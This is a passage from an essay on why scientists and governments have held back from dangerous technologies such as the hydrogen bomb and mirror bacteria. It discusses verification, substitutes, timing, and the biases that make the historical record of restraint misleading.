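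Law played a small part in most of these decisions. The NIH and other funders restrained scientists mainly by attaching conditions to their money, which does not work on companies that fund their own research. Laws are most useful when officials can see who is breaking them. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and each could detect the others' explosions from abroad, as Fermi and Rabi had suggested in 1949. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether a data centre is training a dangerous AI or updating a search engine.

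**A substitute** can make restraint easier, but only if it provides what people want from the technology. Chemists can make many mirror molecules without mirror bacteria, so they lose little by agreeing not to create the bacteria. The United States and the Soviet Union both had designs for very large atomic bombs that could have replaced the hydrogen bomb for most military purposes. According to Goncharov, Soviet scientists considered this substitute in 1950 and rejected it because a hydrogen bomb would also show that they could release almost unlimited energy. A large atomic bomb would not have reassured either country that it had kept up with the other.

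Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of these five factors. Mirror life, for example, has weak rivalry, a low cost, strong professional norms and a good substitute, so nobody can tell which has kept scientists from trying to make it. It is also the only technology in the table that people agreed to avoid long before they could build it. The early timing may matter as much as anything else, because at that stage no company has invested billions and few scientists have built their careers on the technology.

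### Why the record is misleading

When a risky decision turns out well, people can easily become too confident that it was wise. Suppose someone thinks a technology is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to have a 10 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe each time it is used. After one use without a catastrophe, the chance that it is the dangerous kind falls only from 50 to about 47 per cent. After ten such uses, it is still about 26 per cent. Similarly, the fact that no hydrogen bomb has been dropped on a city is only weak evidence that building thousands of them was wise.

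A technology that nobody builds is even harder to judge. If scientists never make mirror bacteria, some people will say in a hundred years that the warning of 2024 saved the world, while others will say that the danger was imaginary. Neither side will have an experiment to support its claim. Temporary restraint is more informative, which is one reason people still discuss the pause in recombinant DNA research so often, though some cite it as a model of responsible caution and others as an example of needless alarm.

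The record also makes restraint look rarer than it is. The hydrogen bomb is well known, but few people have heard of the bomb that Teller proposed in 1954. It would have exploded with the force of 10 billion tons of TNT, more than 600 times as much as Castle Bravo. His colleagues were shocked, and nobody built it. Scientists may have dropped many similar ideas after one conversation and never written them down.

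The record contains no catastrophe that ended civilization, because nobody would be left to write about it. Historians can correct for some of the biases in this record by asking what people knew at the time and what else they could have done, as York did for the hydrogen bomb. His reconstruction is necessarily speculative, but it can reveal mistakes that are not apparent from the outcome. Truman's decision to develop the bomb did not lead to nuclear war, yet he made it without considering a test ban that two of his government's best scientific advisers had come close to proposing.
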